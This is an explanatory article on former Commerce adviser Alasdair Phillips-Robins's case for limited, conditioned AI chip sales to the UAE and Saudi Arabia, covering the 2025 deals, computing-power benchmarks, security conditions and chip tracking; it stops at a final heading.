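# Alasdair Phillips-Robins on the US AI Chip Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

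## The 2025 chip deals and Phillips-Robins's part in the debate

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues that the United States should sell the Gulf states a limited number of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. He would prefer the chips to go to data centers run by American companies, and he wants every sale to carry conditions that Washington can verify and enforce. He was responding to President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, when the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy far more advanced chips than the previous administration would have allowed.

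From 2023 to 2025 Phillips-Robins was a senior policy adviser to Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's commerce secretary, and worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls. He is a lawyer by training and then became a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, whose website profile now lists him as a former fellow. His time in government overlapped with the policies he writes about. The Biden administration cut off chip exports to the Gulf in late 2023 and published a global rule on chip exports in its last weeks. He therefore has inside knowledge of these policies but is not a neutral judge of them, though he has listed their mistakes.

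He has made his case in a series of co-authored articles, mostly with Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie. On 8 May 2025, days before Trump's trip, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned against unlimited chip sales to the Gulf in a *Foreign Policy* article, *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. The same day, Carnegie published their longer study of chip exports worldwide, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). On 16 May, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, they proposed a test for judging the new agreements in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), published on Carnegie's blog Emissary. The test covers the number of chips, who gets them, the security measures and what the other side concedes.

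Phillips-Robins published two more articles in Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy. *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, from later in 2025, is mostly about what the deals left unresolved. He wrote *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) with Winter-Levy and the political scientist Andrew Leber. It came out that summer, soon after the US government loosened its export controls on the UAE in July, a change Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

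Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy stated the worry most plainly in the *Foreign Policy* article. The Gulf states have the money and energy to build very large data centers and lack only the chips. Both countries also have close ties to China, which is Saudi Arabia's top trading partner and the UAE's top non-oil trading partner, so US technology could leak to Beijing through either of them. American AI companies were already struggling to buy enough chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reasoned that each one sold to a Gulf company was one that a US company could not have. They feared that the United States, after half a century of trying to escape its dependence on Middle Eastern oil, would become dependent on Middle Eastern computing power.

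### Why Gulf buyers needed a license

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries because officials feared that China would get access to the chips through intermediaries, as Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Someone might ship the chips on to China, which export control officials call diversion, or a Chinese customer might rent them over the internet, which is usually called remote access.

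Since 2023, a company that wanted to send such chips to the Gulf has needed an export license, which is the government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, runs the system, but the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can all review an application, and each can vote to refuse it or attach conditions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explained that a large request may go through many rounds as the agencies ask the companies for more information and argue over terms. If their staff cannot agree, the dispute moves up to more senior officials and, at least in theory, to the president.

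Licensing is slow, but it gives the US government leverage over the buyer because officials write security conditions into the license. If a sale needs no license, they have to impose those conditions some other way.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case judgment with a worldwide system, the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three groups:

- A small set of close US allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions.
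- Arms-embargoed countries, China and Russia among them, could buy none, as before.
- Everyone else, including the Gulf states, fell into a large middle group. Most shipments there could go ahead, but the rule set numerical caps, demanded more of buyers who wanted to build big computing clusters, and banned the very largest clusters outright.

The rule also covered model weights, the learned parameters of a trained AI system, because a country that obtains a powerful model's weights can skip training one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy read the rule as a whole as a compromise between keeping control of the technology, promoting American products, and using chips as leverage over countries that lean toward neither the United States nor China.

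### The Microsoft-G42 precedent

One large bargain of this kind already existed. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). G42 is hard to separate from the Emirati state because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

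According to Microsoft (2024), the investment came with a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that covered security, trade law and responsible use of AI. Despite the name, the parties were Microsoft and G42, which had consulted both governments closely. G42 also agreed to give up its holdings in Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and removed Huawei equipment. Lim reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024) that this was the main reason the White House liked the deal.

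Later in 2024, the administration approved a shipment of chips to a Microsoft facility in the UAE and, according to GZERO Media, prohibited China, its officials and anyone under sanctions from using the site. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was one of the few companies to receive such licenses under Biden, and credited its work on meeting the cybersecurity and national security requirements.

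Phillips-Robins draws two lessons from the episode. The deal was a fair model of what he wants, with an American company running the site and chips arriving in return for verifiable commitments. But the US government took months to help broker a deal between just two companies, and officials never reached the broader agreement they wanted with the UAE. The deal also didn't settle whether G42 had really broken with China. Hawkins and colleagues noted that some Pentagon officials stayed skeptical. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 dropped Huawei, given how China usually reacts to such moves. That is suggestive at most, since Beijing could have had other reasons to keep quiet.

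### What he wanted in place of the diffusion rule

By early May 2025, the Trump administration had signaled that it would repeal the diffusion rule before it took effect on May 15. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered four options. Washington could write a better system of country groups, require licenses for the whole world and try to keep advanced AI in the United States, drop most controls outside the arms-embargoed countries, or bargain with one government at a time.

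They chose a simpler version of Biden's country groups, with bilateral deals inside the system for the few states that matter most. Their main objection to relying on deals alone was that agencies would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of license applications with no common policy to guide them. Either negotiators would hurry and give valuable technology away for vague trade promises, or applications would pile up and the United States would stop exporting one of its most important products without deciding to. They had in mind the Microsoft-G42 talks and Trump's tariffs, where taking a hard line with every country at once had already forced the administration to retreat.

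They did not favor simply removing the controls either. After the United States restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and they expected it to move again each time the government added a few more countries to the list.

Their version would widen the favored group to include Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union, among others. It would state openly that countries in the middle group could earn promotion. Large American cloud companies would have more freedom to choose where to build abroad, provided that most of their AI computing power stayed in the United States. They were stricter than Biden on one point, wanting to shrink the exemption for small orders because a buyer could set up several shell companies and combine their orders. These changes do not obviously amount to a simple rule, and a special allowance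 for India complicates it further. They conceded that the original rule was complicated because the problem was complicated.

For the Gulf the recommendation was a hard bargain, with limits on investment in China's AI and chip industries as part of the price.

### The deals of May 2025

The administration chose to negotiate bilaterally. It announced on 12 May that it would rescind the diffusion rule, and Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the next day. Gulf buyers still needed licenses, because the 2023 requirement was a separate rule and stayed in force. According to Axios's *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), BIS issued guidance that same week that the Commerce Department still had to approve the deals. The leaders had therefore announced an intention to approve exports, but the approvals had yet to come.

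The official texts give investment totals but almost no information about chips, and the two discussed here include no chip quantities. The most detailed is the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which describes an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity on ten square miles, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the campus and run it in partnership with US companies. The computing power would be reserved for American hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) adds that the UAE would invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and would bring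 its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion.

Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, citing two unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, and US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest for their own data centers in the country. Over three years, that would come to 1.5 million chips, including 300,000 for G42; six years would double both figures. Hawkins and colleagues reported the same terms from their own unnamed sources. Both reports stressed that the talks were continuing and the terms could change, so the figures are best read as the terms under negotiation in mid-May.

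Within weeks, it became clearer who would build the first gigawatt. A project called Stargate UAE would lead it, and Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, named G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the partners in the campus. He said 200 megawatts were planned for 2026, or 4 percent of the full 5 gigawatts. Most of the alarm and most of the enthusiasm focused on the larger figure.

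Official sources give even less detail about the Saudi deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) covers aircraft, gas turbines, arms and some data center investment, but does not mention Humain, the kingdom's new state-backed AI company, or how many chips it might buy. Nvidia (2025) announced that Humain would start with 18,000 of its GB300 chips and install several hundred thousand over five years, in data centers of up to 500 megawatts. According to Just Security, press reports put the Saudi total at around 1 gigawatt.

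### Was there any need to hurry?

The administration justified moving fast by pointing to competition with China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI who led much of the negotiation, wrote at the time that China was catching up quickly and that the country with the fastest-growing circle of partners would win. The implication was that Huawei would sell to the Gulf if the United States did not.

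Phillips-Robins thought this was wrong for the near term, and the production figures he cited support him. China's main chipmaker, SMIC, was on course to make about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2025. Even if all of them had gone to Abu Dhabi, they would have fallen short of the 500,000 chips a year that Washington was discussing, and they were less powerful than Nvidia's latest chips. The first planned deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. He acknowledged that the public estimates might be too low, but China could not yet meet its own demand. The Gulf states could not get chips in bulk from anyone else, so the United States could wait for better terms.

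How long the United States could wait is less clear. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, shared much of Phillips-Robins's concern about oversight and warned that the partnerships might turn out American in name only. But it also saw a risk in delay. China was improving its chips and expanding its cloud companies abroad, and the chance to tie the Gulf to US technology might pass before American institutions could act. Phillips-Robins's position is more persuasive the longer one expects China's chip shortage to last, and expecting it to end soon is a reason to accept looser terms now.

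Those terms were unfinished. One of Freifeld's sources said that a working group, still to be set up, would settle the security requirements and define what counted as an advanced chip. The definition matters because if the agreement counts chips and ignores their computing power, the total computing power it allows grows every time Nvidia releases a faster generation, with no new decision in Washington.

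Just Security listed other missing details: who could use the data centers remotely, what information the US government would receive, and what penalties it could impose for a breach. Nobody had explained how US companies would secure their four-fifths of the chips, or what part G42 would play in managing hardware it did not own. It was also unclear whether the campus would be a single cluster or several smaller ones. If G42 owned the whole site and the US companies only rented space there, the Emirati government might pool all the chips for its own project.

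## Judging how many chips to sell and who should own them

Half a million chips a year sounds like a lot, but the number means little without something to compare it with. In their Emissary article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered three benchmarks, on the assumption that Washington's main concern was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States:

- Exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would carry a manageable risk.
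- If Saudi or Emirati companies could amass more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years, they would be on track to build frontier-scale data centers, meaning ones large enough to train the most advanced AI models of their time.
- If a single company could buy more than a million H100-equivalents by 2027, it might be able to build the world's largest training cluster, a group of linked chips that work on one model.

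An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's public database of AI hardware, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The database describes the measure as an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications, but it allows chips of different generations to be added together.

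Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy did not rate deals that fall between tens of thousands and 400,000. Their lowest benchmark is also based on the number of chips, while the other two are based on computing power. A purchase of 90,000 of Nvidia's newer chips would therefore be within the manageable range by number of chips but well above it by computing power.

Tens of thousands of chips are enough for dangerous work. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, runs advanced nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips, and a Gulf buyer with a similar number could model nuclear weapons or do sophisticated intelligence analysis. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted this risk because customers can already rent clusters of that size over the internet, so refusing the sale would achieve little.

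Export controls have usually focused on how powerful each chip is, but Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips a country can amass matters far more than which type it buys. Developers train the biggest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and need more to serve customers and try out new methods. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for research. The advantage of having more chips also compounds, since better products bring in revenue that pays for more of them.

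The benchmarks are close to the limits in Biden's abandoned diffusion rule. According to the Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought up to 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Companies without that status would have shared a cap of 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if their government signed a security agreement with the United States. A trusted US cloud company could have put up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

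Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected the 7 percent to amount to more than 320,000 H100-equivalents for the largest companies by 2027. The Biden rule would therefore also have let several hundred thousand chips into the Gulf, but divided among several companies. They thought a foreign company at its limit would be about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind the frontier.

### What the Gulf orders come to

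Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that one Nvidia GB200 chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Multiplying the May 2025 chip numbers by that rate gives the third column below. The last column repeats the calculation for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Both columns are simple arithmetic, and neither government has published such totals.

| Buyer | Chips | H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip | H100-equivalents at 8.8 per chip (Rubin) |
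|---|---|---|---|
| Humain, first order | 18,000 | 45,000 | not applicable |
| G42, each year | 100,000 | 250,000 | 880,000 |
| US companies in the UAE, each year | 400,000 | 1 million | 3.5 million |
| Whole UAE quota, each year | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 4.4 million |

Humain's first order is in the manageable range by any count, but G42's share is not. At 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, G42 alone would pass 400,000 after about 19 months and reach 750,000 after three years, still short of the million-plus that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy attributed to the deal. Hawkins and colleagues had reported a similar figure, citing sources who said G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the diffusion rule would have allowed it.

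Faster chips could explain the difference. Reuters reported in Malay Mail (2025) that the quota covered Nvidia's most advanced chips, which could mean Blackwell or Rubin. According to Nvidia, a Rubin chip can do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second and an H100 just under 2 quadrillion, which gives the rate of 8.8 H100s per Rubin chip. If G42 bought Blackwell chips for two years and Rubin chips in the third, the same number of chips would give it nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. An agreement that ran to 2030 would also close the gap.

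The 2.5 rate looks sound for the Blackwell generation. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by analyst firm TrendForce that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 253,000 H100-equivalents for the same 200 megawatts, or about 2.5 per chip. The Rubin rate is less certain because a Rubin chip is only about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit calculations, so the right rate depends on the buyer's intended workload.

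### How the benchmarks have aged

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center grew from the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025 to 300,000 that June and 760,000 by May 2026, doubling about every seven months. It projected that Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, would reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and that a site in Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million in November 2027.

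On these figures, a company that had gathered 400,000 H100-equivalents by May 2027 would only match the largest site of late 2025, leaving it about a year and a half behind. G42's share also looks less alarming. By the end of 2027 it would be about a fifth the size of the projected leader at the 2.5 rate, or 40 percent if the final year's chips were Rubins. A million H100-equivalents would no longer make the world's largest cluster unless the American projects ran very late.

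The worry about the UAE as a whole has held up better. Even at the lower rate, three years of the full quota would be 3.75 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI projects for the largest single site at the start of 2028. Stargate UAE alone could reach 2 million by then, though this projection is uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site, from November 2025, shows two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others.

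In *Foreign Policy*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had described the goal as giving Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the state of the art. Because that goal is relative, it does not go out of date the way a fixed number does. They had allowed for this problem in their proposal for small orders that need no license, which would cut the diffusion rule's limit from about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company to 300, then double it each year for three years as chips improved. They set no such schedule for the 400,000 or the million, so anyone who applies the test now has to update both.

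Phillips-Robins later proposed a limit that would change over time, though for sales to China. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he and Noah Tan took the Trump administration's decision to sell chips to China as given and asked how to limit the harm. They suggested capping sales so that total US computing power stayed about eight or nine times China's, a little below the existing ratio of roughly ten to one, and allowing only chips about as good as those China already makes in volume. They admitted that the ratio is hard to measure, since estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000.

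This extends his earlier view, since he was already converting chips into computing power in May 2025. But a national ratio would be a poor test of a Gulf deal. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. A year of the whole UAE quota, at the 2.5 rate, equals about 6 percent of that, and G42's part about 1 percent. Neither threatens the overall American lead, yet G42's 250,000 H100-equivalents in one place would have come close to the largest data center in the world in mid-2025. His worry about the Gulf is how much computing power one company or government can concentrate, whereas with China he worries about what a rival country can do with all its chips, which change hands easily once they are inside its borders.

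### Who should own the chips

That is also why Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would rather see the chips go to several competing companies than to one, which in the Gulf would probably be state-backed. They thought several competitors were less likely to move frontier development abroad and more likely to sell useful products built on US technology. A government could still take over the data centers and pool the chips, but they expected that to be difficult. Epoch AI's account of the technology gives them some support, since companies rarely link several campuses into one training cluster and have so far done it only below the frontier scale. But the UAE plans to put 5 gigawatts on a single campus, and dividing the chips among companies offers less protection if the companies share a site.

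Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say that if a few companies are to receive very large shipments, they should be subsidiaries of big US companies or joint ventures between American ones. With a US company ultimately responsible, officials would have less reason to fear that someone will pass the technology to an adversary or use it to spy on Americans, and more ways to respond if something went wrong. They would have far less influence over a Gulf company with sole control of its chips.

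Even with American ownership, the two governments would still have to decide which of them has the final say over the AI systems built and run at the site. Cloud companies see little of what customers do with rented chips. The host government could also seize the building, whoever owns it.

G42's role in Abu Dhabi makes these problems harder. If G42 owns the land, buildings and power supply, and an American company rents space there for its own chips, the American company runs the software and chooses the customers, while G42 controls physical access and electricity. If G42 also owns the chips and rents out their computing power, the American company is a customer. Officials could truthfully say in either case that the site serves American firms.

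Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them. The first 200 megawatts need about as many chips as G42 would reportedly get in one year, so G42 could supply them without using any of the 80 percent meant for US companies. The reported 80–20 split is therefore a poor guide to who controls the chips. Under the Emissary benchmarks, G42's chips there should count toward the 400,000 for Gulf companies even if OpenAI uses them all.

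### Would the industry move abroad?

American ownership of the chips would not resolve Phillips-Robins's other objection, which is about where the industry builds. In *Foreign Policy*, he and Winter-Levy warned that selling chips only to US companies in the Gulf could still start a race to the bottom. If one AI developer cuts its costs with cheap Gulf energy and capital, the others will feel pressure to follow, and an industry that the administration has promised to build in America will gradually move overseas.

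This is consistent with their preference for US-run sites only if Washington also limits what American companies may build in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed barring those companies from moving their largest and most sophisticated operations there, but they never specified a numerical limit. Their 400,000 benchmark applies to Saudi and Emirati companies. The reported terms would have given US companies in the UAE a million H100-equivalents a year.

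Their advice on the diffusion rule made the gap wider. In the Carnegie study, they recommended dropping the 7 percent limit for individual countries. They thought it added little security, because the rule also had security requirements and capped the share of a company's AI chips in the middle group as a whole at 25 percent. But if 7 percent of a company's computing power is 320,000 H100-equivalents, 25 percent is about 1.1 million, and without the country limit the company could put all of that in Abu Dhabi. The diffusion rule's separate ban on the largest clusters would have prevented the worst case, so a replacement without the country limit would need a similar ban.

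Supporters of the deals thought this worry was backwards. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the agreements would increase the computing power available to American AI companies, because US power grids were reaching their limits and the Gulf had energy to spare. Gulf investors could also borrow cheaply and would finance data centers in the United States as well as at home. G42 was already running a 10-megawatt site in Texas and had a 70-megawatt campus in New York State. Patel and his co-authors called non-US operations a tiny part of the total, but they reached that conclusion by treating G42 as closely tied to the American side, which Phillips-Robins doubts.

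Whether chip sales to the Gulf hurt American companies depends on whether those companies are short of chips or electricity. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips, each one that G42 buys leaves one fewer for other buyers. If American companies have chips but lack the electricity to run them, a Gulf site adds capacity that would otherwise not exist. Scarcity is also less of a concern for chips that American companies would run in the UAE, since they could still use them. The UAE's promise to match its own data centers with ones in the United States would bring in money and buildings, but the American data centers would need chips too.

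The capital argument is strongest for smaller cloud companies with weak credit. The largest companies have had little trouble spending. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $413 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up 84 percent in a year, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy gave two different accounts of American energy supply. In *Foreign Policy* they called the fear of a power shortage overblown, because regulators could speed up permits and companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. In the Carnegie study they wrote that the United States would probably struggle to bring enough power online in time, and that its companies would have to slow down without electricity from its allies. Both times they concluded that allies should come before the Gulf, but in the Carnegie study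 they conceded much of what supporters of the deals say about American power. CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) also described American construction as severely constrained by permits and grid capacity, and said the Gulf offered easier rules as well as energy and money. Patel and his co-authors added that Europe had missed its chance because of power shortages and slow permitting. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy did not show that their preferred allies could build as fast as Abu Dhabi.

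The construction record since then mostly supports them. In the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the three largest operating sites and the five largest planned ones are all American. The largest operating site is Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI, the main user of Stargate UAE, has a bigger project in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists that site with a projected 2 gigawatts and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, about twice the Abu Dhabi project on both counts. American companies evidently found a great deal of power without moving their largest sites to the Gulf.

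It is too early to call the race to the bottom a false alarm. The ranking includes planned sites only once construction has started, and the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus, if completed, would have more than twice the capacity of the largest site on the list, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 gigawatts. Export controls also held back Gulf orders for much of this period, so American companies may have built at home partly because they had little choice. The first approvals for G42 and Humain came only in November 2025 and covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips for each company, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

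## Setting security conditions and checking that they are met

The 35,000 chips approved for each of G42 and Humain fall within the range that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered manageable, but the two still wanted security measures at the core of any deal. They worried that chips could be diverted to China, that Chinese customers could use them remotely, and that the Emirati or Saudi government could use them for surveillance, hacking or spying on Americans. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against the others.

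Most of the evidence in the *Foreign Policy* article is about relationships with Beijing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that the Chinese and Emirati air forces had exercised together in Xinjiang, that Sheikh Tahnoon had deep connections in Beijing, and that G42 had broken with Huawei under American pressure. They thought Saudi Arabia might be even less reliable. China buys more Saudi oil than any other country does, and the kingdom is a dialogue partner in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that China leads. Saudi Arabia also needs Russia's help to keep oil prices high, and it drew closer to Moscow after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

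None of this shows that either country has passed an American chip to China. The charge against G42 is more specific. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) refers to the company's "alleged history of technology transfers to China". Trade and military exercises are weaker evidence, but they show that both governments have reasons to please Beijing, which is a good argument for checking that they keep their promises.

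Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that the UAE and Saudi Arabia both have a "disturbing habit" of spying on US citizens, and that advanced AI could greatly strengthen both states' surveillance and cyber operations. They gave no examples.

### The five conditions

Under the first condition in the Emissary article, companies that receive large numbers of chips would have to cut financial ties to China, Russia and other US adversaries and remove those countries' technology. This would prevent a Chinese shareholder from having any influence over the data center and keep Huawei's networking equipment out of it.

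Ownership is easy to disguise, however. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect it, through a web of companies, to past Chinese state investment. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the Chinese technology company Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A lender can have strong influence over a company without owning a share of it. Companies based in the US can also be Chinese-owned. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, described one buyer that changed its name after the US blacklisted its Chinese parent.

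One difficulty specific to the Gulf is that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds. A condition on G42 alone would not prevent one of those funds from continuing to buy Chinese holdings, even if G42 sold all of its own.

The second condition is cybersecurity. Large data centers that develop or run advanced models would follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely and meet the US government's standard for contractors who handle unclassified data. The main purpose is to stop hackers from stealing technology such as model weights. The contractor standard looks low for what Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call some of America's most sensitive intellectual property, since a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to steal a frontier model than ordinary contractor files. Cybersecurity rules also do little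 to restrain a host government that can send its own officials into the building.

The third condition would bar Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced AI models, or for any military or intelligence purpose. It depends on the cloud company knowing who its customers are and what they are doing.

Under the fourth condition, a buyer would need US approval before re-exporting chips or transferring them to another company. Smugglers will not ask for approval, but any unapproved transfer would itself be a violation, so US officials could act without first proving that the chips reached China.

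The fifth requires regular reports to the US government on where the chips are and how the buyer protects them, along with help in investigations. The reliability of these reports depends on how well they are checked. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 through November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them, more than a third. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

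None of the five conditions bars the host government from using its own chips for surveillance or hacking. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy relied on American ownership and broader guarantees of US control over AI governance to address that danger. This omission is the largest gap in their list, because G42 would own chips outright under the reported terms.

### Why not ban Chinese customers altogether?

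Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected some defense hawks to demand a ban on every cloud customer from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The two opposed such a ban because the United States gains when Chinese companies depend on foreign cloud services. Presumably a company that can rent computing power abroad has less reason to buy it from Huawei, and Washington can threaten to cut off the service. They also thought a ban would help split the digital world into rival blocs and undermine America's long-standing defense of the open internet.

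Hawks reply that access matters more than location. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safeguards must cover the computing power as well as the chips. Phillips-Robins would agree when that power is used to train advanced models. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can allow ordinary cloud use while blocking dangerous use.

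Events have strengthened the hawks' case. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In August 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. So Chinese developers depend on foreign data centers, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted, but they have gained a great deal from using them.

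The US government has since chosen a limit based on quantity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

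The limit allows ordinary cloud use but not the training of a large model. A cloud company can measure how much computing power it rents out far more easily than it can learn what customers use it for. But the limit also restricts large commercial uses that Phillips-Robins would have allowed.

### What an inspection can show

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the host government to back the conditions with legal guarantees. They also wanted American companies and officials to have enough access to verify how and where US systems were being used. The UAE has since committed to protecting US technology, and BIS cited those commitments when it relaxed its controls in July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A guarantee lets Washington hold the host government responsible, but it is least useful when that government is itself misusing the chips.

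Checking where chips are is the easier part. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen favored "pings", with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi, more than 6,000 kilometers away.

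In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the costs. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still warned that pings have serious limitations and that policymakers had given them too little attention. For example, a chip that never goes online cannot respond to a ping, and a missing response could mean that the chip was stolen or is just in storage.

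Neither a ping nor a visit shows what a chip is doing. Suppose a data center in Abu Dhabi holds 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A shell company registered in Singapore rents 10,000 of them for three months, claiming it will build software for banks. A Chinese AI developer pays the bills, and its engineers log in through Singapore to train a new model.

An American inspector matches the serial numbers to the export records and finds all 100,000 chips. The ping test confirms this. Both results are correct, but the Chinese developer is still using the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, about 33 times the new US threshold.

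To discover this, the inspector would need to know who owns the customer, where its money comes from and where its engineers are. The cloud company could also notice that 10,000 linked chips had been running at full power for weeks, which looks much more like training a model than testing bank software. But it has little incentive to look closely at a customer that pays on time. The US rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a convincing disguise may protect the supplier as well as the customer.

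Megaspeed is close to a real example. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Grunewald notes that *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the count is good evidence against smuggling, but Alibaba could still have been using those chips.

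### Are server racks too big to smuggle?

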